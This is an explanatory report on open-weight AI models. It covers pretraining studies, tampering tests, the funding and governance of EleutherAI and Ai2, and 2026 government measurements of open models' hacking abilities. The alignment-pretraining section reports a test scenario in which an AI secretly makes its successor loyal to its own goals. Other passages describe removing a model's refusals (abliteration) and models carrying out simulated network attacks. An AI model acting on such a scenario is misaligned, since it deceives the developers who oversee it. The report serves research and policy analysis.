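Other researchers have added or rewritten pretraining text to change how a model behaves. Maini, Goyal and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, describe an early attempt in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text that included rewritten versions of harmful passages. Some rewrites turned a passage into a refusal, and others put it in a context that explained what was wrong. For example, a passage might become a conversation in which a parent explains a sensitive subject to a middle-school-age child. The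 researchers released the datasets and the tool they used to score text for safety.

O'Brien and colleagues tested several of these models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently more resistant to further training than an unfiltered one. This fits their view that filtering can limit what a model knows but not its willingness to help.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models learn to misbehave from reading about AI systems that misbehave. The web has many such accounts, from science fiction to papers on AI safety. The researchers, several of them at Geodesic, compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The first was EleutherAI's unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with a new midtraining stage. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI from the training text. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and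 added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the rest to test whether the effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

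| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to new scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding more of them made no difference on the new scenarios, and the filter that lowered the rate also removed neutral and positive discussion of AI.

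The benefit lasted after the researchers turned the models into assistants with a version of Ai2's Olmo 3 recipe. When the prompt told the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that can recognise it. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them only near the end of training worked almost as well, so a developer could try the method without retraining a model from scratch.

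The tests used small models and two-choice questions, and a model that picks the better answer might act differently when it has tools and a long task. The method also addresses a different danger than Deep Ignorance does. It might make a downloaded model less likely to deceive an honest user, but someone who wants a deceptive model can still train one. The effect survived harmless further training, but that is little evidence that it would survive a deliberate attempt to reverse it.

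The study is a good example of what fully open releases contribute. A small non-profit built on EleutherAI's model and software and Ai2's training data, and used its own compute to study the variable it cared about. Each main run still took about 20,000 H100 hours.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. On tests of dangerous abilities, these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with the open-weight models already available, they may have added a little in biology but did not substantially advance what was possible. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

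Trying to make a model dangerous before releasing it is a sensible way to measure marginal risk, but the result is only as good as the attempt. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its test was demanding for 2025. However, attackers can keep trying for years with better methods and data. OpenAI also chose the threshold and judged its own result.

Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published pre-release tests of this kind.

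### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues set out a research agenda of 16 technical problems in five groups. The 22 authors include Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on the risks of releasing weights, and researchers from Hugging Face and the AI Security Institute. The team also checked which safeguards developers mentioned in the technical reports of ten popular language models released in 2025, choosing the most downloaded from each of ten organisations.

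| Group | An example of what researchers don't know | Developers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Can a model piece together dangerous abilities from text that a filter approved? | 6 of 10 |
| Training that resists tampering | Can a safeguard stop a model from using dangerous text it finds online, and survive further training? | 0 of 10 |
| Tampering tests | Which changes to a model reveal the worst it could do? | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
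| Staged release | If a developer keeps part of a model on its own servers, can users reconstruct that part? | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing models | Can a developer mark weights so that the mark survives later changes? | 0 of 10 |

A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so the last column shows only what developers reported. Of the six mentions of training data, two are at most three sentences long, and some describe later stages of training instead of pretraining. At least one developer has changed its practice since then. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 report mentioned none of the five safeguards, but the company later released GLM-5.3 in stages.

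The last two groups of problems include tracing modified models after release and verifying what data a model was trained on. If researchers could reliably trace a modified model to its parent, a site such as Hugging Face could find the descendants of a model that turned out to be dangerous. Current methods would need millions of comparisons to map the whole site, and they struggle with models made by merging several others. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a developer had left certain data out of training without revealing the rest of the training data, but they take far too much computation to use on a large model.

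Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to do this research, because enough effort will defeat any safeguard and most of the benefit goes to others. They want developers to publish methods and test results as well as weights. Open labs have not solved how to do this safely for filtering, since others need to see a filter to improve it, but a filter that finds dangerous text could also help someone collect it. EleutherAI published its code and models but withheld the text it had removed.

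### Who would be stopped

Filtering offers the most protection against people who download a model and remove its refusals, or who use a copy with the refusals already removed. Abliteration makes a model willing to answer, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Filtering a large model's training data might work nearly as well against these users as it did with EleutherAI's small models, as long as the users don't supply the missing information themselves.

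Filtering pretraining data offers much less protection against someone who has relevant text and knows how to train a model. That person needs more time and better data than they would with an unfiltered model, but the computing is cheap. They could then publish the retrained model for others to use. A government or large company could avoid the filter altogether by training its own model.

Filtering one model's training data also gives little protection while people can download an unfiltered model that is just as capable. It would protect more if most leading open-weight developers filtered the same subjects, because an attacker would then have to use an older or weaker model. This is plausible because filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed to train EleutherAI's models, and a developer that releases new models regularly could filter the data for its next one.

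Nobody has measured how much these safeguards would reduce actual harm. WMDP-Bio tests written knowledge, and in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, even unfiltered leading models did not clearly help novices complete the work. If a lack of practical skill is the main obstacle for a would-be attacker, removing facts from a model prevents little harm today. Removing them would matter more in models that can guide a novice through the practical work, but published filtering experiments have used much weaker models.

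## Money, staff and control: how open labs are run, 2020 to 2026

The computing for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, equal to almost a fifth of EleutherAI's total spending in 2024. An open lab gives its models away, so a donor, a government or a company with other income has to pay for them. These funders affect how large a model the lab can train and whether it can keep its staff, and they may also affect its views on releasing models.

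### EleutherAI's donors and accounts

EleutherAI started with borrowed computers and no paid staff. Its first computers came from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers the company's AI chips. By early 2021, two cloud companies, CoreWeave and Spell, were giving it time on graphics chips. In 2022, Phang and colleagues also thanked Stability AI, the cloud company Lambda and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, for their support.

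EleutherAI had free chips, but its volunteers were unpaid and most had other jobs. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* gives this as the main reason it became a non-profit in early 2023. Shivanshu Purohit, then its chief engineer, told The NonProfit Times that becoming a non-profit also let it take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* also lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Friedman and the design company Canva as donors.

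EleutherAI is a US charity, so it has to make its tax returns public. Its return for 2024, republished on the website Siviq, includes the previous year's totals.

| EleutherAI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $1.96 million | $2.81 million |
| Spending | $1.35 million | $2.57 million |
| Pay and benefits, within that spending | $1.18 million | $1.95 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $0.61 million | $0.84 million |

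EleutherAI's savings would have covered about four months of spending at its 2024 rate. It also has few donors. Of the $4.77 million it received over the two years, $4.17 million came from the portions of large donors' gifts above roughly $95,000 per donor. The public copy of its tax return omits the donors' names.

The accounts probably understate EleutherAI's resources. It spent only $69,450 on information technology in 2024, about a seventh of the computing bill for *Deep Ignorance*, so most of its computing presumably still comes as gifts or through partners. Biderman said in her statement to the US Senate that EleutherAI shared a grant of time on the government's largest supercomputer with the Canadian institute Mila and the German non-profit LAION. In return, they taught the supercomputer's staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory how to train language models.

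Philanthropists concerned with AI risk began supporting EleutherAI later. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down an early funding request from Connor Leahy because EleutherAI seemed to be doing mostly capabilities research, though the fund was interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, later recommended $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability and hire researchers to help her. Spread evenly, that is about $660,000 a year, or nearly a quarter of EleutherAI's 2024 income.

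EleutherAI reports 15 staff today, the same number as on its 2024 return, but it has trouble keeping them. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025) that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired her employees away for three or four times their pay. She earned $200,000 in 2024. Hailey Schoelkopf and Alex Mallen, who were leading authors on the Pythia and quirky-model papers, were among the six best-paid people on the 2024 return, and neither is on the current staff list.

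### Who decides what EleutherAI works on

In 2022 EleutherAI had no formal membership, and nobody assigned projects. Someone with a research question tried a few experiments, recruited volunteers on the Discord server and, once the plan was clear enough, asked for a share of the group's computing power. Phang and colleagues thought that working in public brought in strangers who could help and made people more willing to discuss failed experiments.

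EleutherAI's volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and other groups could read about an idea on its server and publish it first without giving credit. EleutherAI sometimes resorted to citing its own tweets to show that it had the idea first.

Outsiders can still start projects this way. Work on one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models moved to the server in June 2023, after a researcher opened a thread there. EleutherAI provided computing power, and three of the five authors chose to list it as their affiliation. EleutherAI's count of more than 200 papers therefore includes work that its employees did not lead.

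EleutherAI says it does not distinguish strongly between employees, volunteers and researchers from other institutions on its Discord server. It asks people who come to learn about AI research to mostly watch, and it runs a mentored programme, the Summer of Open AI Research. Paid staff have more settled roles. EleutherAI lists seven people who work on models, data, evaluation and computing, and three who work on interpretability and safety, so more of its staff work on shared infrastructure than its mission statement suggests.

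A volunteer at EleutherAI can still start a small experiment, but a large training run needs a partner willing to pay for it. The Open Philanthropy grant specified both a researcher and a subject. Funders therefore have much influence over EleutherAI's bigger projects, even if nobody gives its researchers orders.

A board legally controls EleutherAI. Its three members in 2024 were Biderman, computer scientist Colin Raffel and Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque. EleutherAI had said in 2023 that Leahy would be a director, while The NonProfit Times described him as an adviser. He does not appear on the 2024 return.

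Having a donor's founder on so small a board is an obvious conflict of interest. Under EleutherAI's policy, the whole board checks each decision for conflicts, and a director who has one cannot vote. Volunteers cannot elect directors, since the institute has no members with that power. The institute also reported that no outside accountant had audited its finances and that it does not publish its governing documents or conflict-of-interest policy, though it once left its training logs open to anyone who found them.

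### What non-profit status guarantees

EleutherAI is a 501(c)(3), the usual form for an American charity. It has no shareholders, and it must use its money for its charitable purposes and file a public return every year. It could still keep its next model private, charge for access or turn down every volunteer without losing its status, provided that the work served its stated purposes.

A lab's funding and openness can change, as OpenAI's did. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and raised about $137 million in donations over four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk. In 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could pay investors a limited profit. The next year it kept GPT-3's weights private. Foundations now ask Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

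Biderman says she turned down a well-known venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget, if its leaders gave up its charitable status. The Chronicle does not name the investor, but EleutherAI is still a charity with a budget of a few million dollars. The refusal is good evidence that its current leaders want to keep it a charity, though a future board could decide differently.

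### Ai2 and the Allen fortune

Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014 and later endowed it with $125 million, the Chronicle reports. In recent years, however, Ai2 has not covered its costs with returns from an invested endowment. According to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, it spent $97.3 million in 2022 and ended the year with net assets of $15.9 million. In 2024, new contributions made up 99% of its income.

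| Ai2 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $103.2 million | $110.9 million | $205.8 million |
| Spending | $97.3 million | $110.9 million | $145.4 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $15.9 million | $18.1 million | $81.5 million |

Ai2 spent about 56 times as much as EleutherAI in 2024. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, earned $2.08 million, more than EleutherAI's total spending on pay and benefits. Ai2's board had seven unpaid members, including its chair, Bill Hilf, and Allen's sister Jody. Since 2023 Ai2 has filed its returns as a private foundation, a category that usually covers charities with few sources of money.

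Much of that money comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, another Allen organisation. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, the fund has $3.1 billion, prefers applied AI and awards grants for particular proposals. A lab funded this way has to persuade the fund of each project's value. That is harder for a general-purpose language model than for a tool that spots illegal fishing, because the lab cannot promise one specific practical result.

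Ai2's other large source of funding is a five-year, $152 million project, backed by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for scientific research. That is about $30 million a year, or a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024.

### Ai2 loses its leaders to Microsoft

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that Farhadi was leaving. Peter Clark, who had filled in after the previous chief executive left in 2022, took over again while the board looked for a successor. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left too.

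Hilf, speaking for the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and that the two men had discussed his departure for about six months. Hilf thought it "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and said the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was a good use of charitable money. He also said Ai2 would keep developing Olmo and had full funding for its 2026 plans.

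Farhadi did not give this reason in his statement. He listed more than 300 releases and 33 million downloads, and wrote that Ai2 was entering its next phase "from a position of real strength". The two accounts are compatible, but his next job supports Hilf's. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that Farhadi, Lebrecht and the research leaders Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna were joining Microsoft. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington.

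Six more Ai2 researchers followed: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that they had joined the company's Superintelligence team, led by Mustafa Suleyman, and that their work included the training that follows pretraining. Microsoft wants to rely less on OpenAI for its models, and Ai2's staff had years of experience building models.

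The Decoder linked the departures to the change in Ai2's funding, while Hilf put more weight on the cost of computing. Both could be true, since a funder that prefers applied work has less reason to pay for ever larger training runs. Nobody involved seems to have claimed that releasing models was the problem.

The ten people who left were about a twentieth of Ai2's staff, but they included Hajishirzi, who led both Olmo and the $152 million project. Hilf had promised that Ai2's commitments would not change, though that was before the press reported her move. The loss was somewhat smaller because Ai2 had already published Olmo's data, code and training logs, which its remaining staff and everyone else can build on. A private company would have kept these materials, but they do not include the judgement of people who have trained several models and seen the runs go wrong.

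Ai2 has kept publishing since then, with more emphasis on science. In November 2026 Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Ai2 will use the money to turn NeuralGCM, Google's AI weather model, into an open-source tool for projecting the climate over the next 5 to 50 years, and will release the training code. It has also advertised a job on CellOLMo, which adapts open language models to study brain cells in Alzheimer's disease (*Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*). For that job, it asks for a commitment to releasing code, data and weights.

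Ai2 still releases general language models. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a fully open research assistant on 1 December 2026, the day after Olmicro appeared. But DR Tulu 2 has 4 billion weights and the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion, compared with 32 billion for the larger Olmo 3. Models of this size are useful to researchers with small budgets, and they fit Hilf's doubts about trying to keep up with the largest companies.

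Ai2 began turning to applied work before Farhadi left. In early 2025 Ted Schmitt, who runs its conservation work, told the Chronicle that non-profits should look for work that companies leave out, and mentioned ethics, safety and help for poorer countries. By then Ai2's wildlife tracking system had already helped to identify the first documented case of bird flu in a wild cougar.

### Governments as funders

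Governments have paid for larger open models than American charities have. Examples are MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model and BigScience's BLOOM. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre is one of the partners behind Apertus, so the people building the model work directly with the people who run the supercomputer.

Groups with state support still depend on their funders. After BigScience ended, no permanent institute existed to maintain BLOOM the way EleutherAI maintains its testing software. MBZUAI, a permanent university, can plan further ahead, but it relies heavily on one government.

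Governments that fund labs may also want models that work well in their languages, less reliance on American companies, or prestige. Open models mostly suit these aims better, because local businesses and universities can use them freely instead of renting access. But a government lab might find it harder to publish work that embarrasses its government, or to campaign against a law, as EleutherAI did in California.

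Biderman argued in 2023 that the United States was falling behind in this respect. She regularly met French and Chinese doctoral students doing work that their American counterparts could not attempt, and the students credited their governments' spending on computers for universities. The public project at Ai2 partly addresses this, but Nvidia's share in it means that it still depends on a company.

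### Nvidia buys Hugging Face

Most open labs also depend on Hugging Face to host their models for download. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93bn and promised to leave it open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*).

Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep that promise. People who download models need chips to run them, and most buy or rent Nvidia's. Closing the site would drive away the users who make it valuable.

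An open site could still favour its owner. Nvidia publishes its own models, and Hugging Face decides how visitors find models and which ones it recommends. Nvidia also competes with other chipmakers, including Google, so it might put less effort into making models run well on rivals' chips. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a search ranking changed for a technical or a commercial reason. A promise to keep the site open would be easier to check if it covered rankings, support for rival chips and the rules for removing models, including the thousands altered to remove their refusals.

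Open labs have some protection if they need to leave Hugging Face, because others can legally copy most of what they have published. At two bytes per weight, the Pythia models and all their checkpoints take up about 15 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Serving millions of downloads would cost more than storing the files, and labs would lose part of their audience because a new site would not have Hugging Face's users.

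The purchase also puts several kinds of support for open labs under one owner. Nvidia sells the chips that labs train on and helps to fund Ai2's largest project. Hugging Face has given money to EleutherAI, convened BigScience and campaigned with EleutherAI in Brussels and Sacramento. When Hugging Face next writes to legislators about open models, its owner will be a company that sells most of the hardware those models run on.

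The sums involved are very unequal:

| What the money paid for | Date | Amount | Multiple of EleutherAI's 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything EleutherAI did | 2024 | $2.57 million | 1 |
| Training Ai2's Olmo 3 32B, at $2 per chip-hour | 2025 | $2.75 million | 1.1 |
| Everything Ai2 did | 2024 | $145.4 million | 56 |
| Ai2's project with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia | Five years | $152 million | 59 |
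| Training Google's Gemini (estimate) | Reported February 2025 | $191 million | 74 |
| Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | September 2026 | $12.93 billion | About 5,000 |

The Chronicle's figure for Gemini covers a single, now old model, and Google's newer ones may well have cost more. It still exceeds Ai2's entire spending in 2024, which covered 200 staff and dozens of projects. A non-profit can occasionally afford to train a good model of moderate size, but not to compete for the largest.

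### Do funders shape the labs' views?

The companies that donated to EleutherAI stood to gain from open models. CoreWeave and Lambda rent out chips for running them, Hugging Face hosts them, and Stability AI became known for releasing one that generates images. EleutherAI's arguments for publishing weights help its donors' businesses, so it is reasonable to ask whether the donors have influenced those arguments.

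EleutherAI's founders set out in July 2020 to publish a copy of GPT-3, before CoreWeave, Hugging Face or Stability AI had given them anything. This suggests that the donors more likely chose a group that already supported open release than persuaded it to do so. Their funding can still distort a debate, because researchers whose views suit a wealthy company can hire staff and write to legislators, while those whose views don't may have to work in their spare time.

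The best evidence of EleutherAI's independence is the 2024 paper that Biderman and an EleutherAI colleague helped write with Kapoor. It found considerable marginal risk from open models used to fake sexual images of real people. Stability AI, which had released the best-known open image generator, had given EleutherAI money, and its founder sat on EleutherAI's board that year. The paper did not call for a ban, but its finding was plainly unwelcome to a company in that business.

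In another example, Open Philanthropy paid Belrose's team to study interpretability, and in 2025 the team published evidence that sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular methods, can give different results depending on how training starts. A funder that cares about the truth should welcome this finding, but a team trying to please its sponsor might have chosen a more encouraging subject.

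However, EleutherAI and its commercial donors have usually agreed on whether to restrict the release of weights. EleutherAI opposed SB 1047 together with Hugging Face and has continued to take public positions, including in a letter on open-weight models that it signed in July 2026. Its researchers may simply believe what they write. A clearer test would be whether EleutherAI would support a restriction that cost Hugging Face or CoreWeave a lot of business, but it has not yet publicly faced that choice.

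Money has had a clearer effect on what labs study. The Long-Term Future Fund would not support EleutherAI as a whole but was willing to consider its alignment researchers, and Open Philanthropy paid only for interpretability. EleutherAI had announced its turn towards this research before that grant, so the money strengthened an existing plan. At Ai2, the main funder's preference for applied work and Google's payment for work on a Google model both favour science over general language models. Ai2 had already been moving that way, but it would now have fewer potential funders if it wanted to train a bigger Olmo.

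Supporters of release sometimes accuse people who warn about open models of protecting closed companies. A company such as Anthropic would gain if the law kept free rivals off the market. But the funding choices of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, are harder to explain as an attempt to protect its shares. It bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, saying that it wanted to help the company keep its ethical commitments, but it also funds EleutherAI, an open lab that campaigns against restrictions, and has supported antitrust cases against Google.

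The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter that Leahy signed, received $10 million from Musk in 2015. He now owns an AI company, but he gave the money eight years before founding it, when there were no powerful open models to restrict. The pause would also have required closed labs to stop their largest projects. An auditor checked the institute's 2025 accounts, and its *Financial Statements* are in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists. EleutherAI's 2024 accounts were unaudited. An audit can confirm how much an organisation received and spent, but not whether a donor influenced its views.

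Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded EleutherAI through its programme on the risks of advanced AI. Many people concerned about those risks want limits on releasing the strongest models. EleutherAI took the money and still opposed SB 1047. This is some evidence that the grant did not secure its agreement, although the grant was for interpretability research and did not require a position on the bill. Funders concerned about these risks probably have the same kind of influence as the companies do. They can pay researchers who already share their concerns to work on them full-time, which gives those researchers more time to publish and to advise governments.

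## 2026: the dispute over powerful open-weight models

In July 2024 a US government report recommended against restricting open weights, but also recommended that officials track how quickly open models caught up with closed ones. Two years later, British and American government testers published such a comparison of the models' hacking abilities. In the same month the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington talked of cracking down on Chinese AI. Much of the American technology industry then signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic declined to sign.

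### How far behind open models are

The British estimate comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

To calculate a lag, testers find a closed model that scored about the same as the open one and compare release dates:

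lag = open model's release date − matching closed model's release date

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. AISI tested it on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier in November 2025.

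DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was never among the best models at hacking. A lag of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model better than it describes open models in general.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches the model's hacking ability to Opus 4.6 and its general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI combines many tests by estimating how able each model is and how hard each task is at the same time, so it can compare models that took different tests. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten:

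odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about a 91% chance when its ability is 400 points higher.

A lag in months does not measure how much weaker the open model is. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only two months earlier, scored 57.2%. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

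CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards when it measured their ability. This makes the comparison of skill fair, but the public does not get those versions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. For an attacker whose requests the best closed models refuse, a weaker open model may already be the most useful one available. AISI also found the open models cheaper, estimating that a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

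Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

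Estimates for the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, differ. CAISI put it about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index of hacking ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives its result. For general ability, the most recent figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

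| Open-weight model | What testers compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months | CAISI, in The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days | Raschka |

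Meanwhile, closed models kept improving. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was monitoring the network and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

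OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If the lag is four to seven months, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. That projection relies on a few earlier models, and a big jump in capability may take longer to copy.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The industry's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), began with about two dozen signatories and now has more than 200. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Nvidia and Microsoft led it. Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days after the letter.

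| Subject | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Start-ups and universities can build on a strong model without training one | Agrees |
| Competition | Rivalry among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers lowers costs | Agrees, for some uses |
| Control | Customers can keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier | Agrees |
| Loss of control | Developers cannot control released weights, and modified copies are hard to trace | Agrees, and adds that developers can hardly monitor their use |
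| Defence | Defenders need models as capable as those attackers use | Thinks attackers may gain more, particularly in biology |
| Safeguards | More people can find weaknesses and develop protections | Thinks openness is at least as likely to make this harder |
| Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) | Use targeted laws against unlawful copying, not sweeping restrictions | Agrees, and wants a crackdown on copying at industrial scale |
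| New rules | Avoid premature restrictions and respond to demonstrated harms | Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models |

Neither side wants to ban open weights. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one. He also wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little against criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

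The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a strong model that anyone can download. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find and fix a flaw. Amodei's is biology, where he fears a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. Both could be right, because a software company can release a patch far faster than a government can vaccinate a population. But neither offers much evidence, and the best laboratory trial so far, which used models from 2025, did not clearly show that AI helped novices with the practical work.

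Amodei slightly overstates the claim about safeguards that he rejects. He objects to the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, but the letter mostly says that openness "may" improve safety. There are good examples to support the letter, since much research on tampering and interpretability needs published weights. But even a better safeguard may not stay in place once people can change the weights.

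The more important disagreement for lawmakers is about timing. The letter calls for protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants developers to test all models, open or closed, for dangerous abilities before release, and to base any special treatment of open models on the results. The letter's approach would come too late for weights that had already spread, while Amodei's might block a model that would never have hurt anyone.

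Amodei does not think bad results would be inevitable for open models. He mentions Anthropic's work with AE Studio on modular training, which might let a developer delete dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it.

### What the signatories and Anthropic stand to gain

Nvidia, Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon do more business when more people run open models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed too, has also argued for more open AI development in Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*. Google and OpenAI have less obvious motives, since they earn money from closed models. They did not sign at first but did so over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Both also publish some open models, and signing spared them the criticism that Anthropic received.

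The White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, and he opposed one. But his other proposals would also help Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors, and mandatory testing would cost it relatively little because it already tests its models. Nvidia has a financial interest too, because chip controls would reduce its sales. Neither company is a neutral judge of the risks, though either could still be right about them.

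EleutherAI signed the letter, as did its past donors CoreWeave, Lambda and Hugging Face. EleutherAI had its own reasons to sign, since the letter asks the government to give researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, both of which EleutherAI makes. The interpretability company Goodfire also signed. Ai2 is not on the list, but this is weak evidence that it disagreed, since in 2025 it had urged the White House to support open research.

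### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August, three weeks after the letter, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by putting GLM-5.2's base model through longer and more varied further training, mostly aimed at programming, rather than pretraining a new model. By Z.ai's own tests, this raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had deliberately added training on finding flaws but had not intended such a large increase in the ability to exploit them. A developer therefore needs to test a model again after further training, even if it has already tested the base model.

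Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. The delay did happen, but Wagner was not a neutral observer, because Concordia had helped write Z.ai's risk management framework.

Z.ai said it trained the model to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

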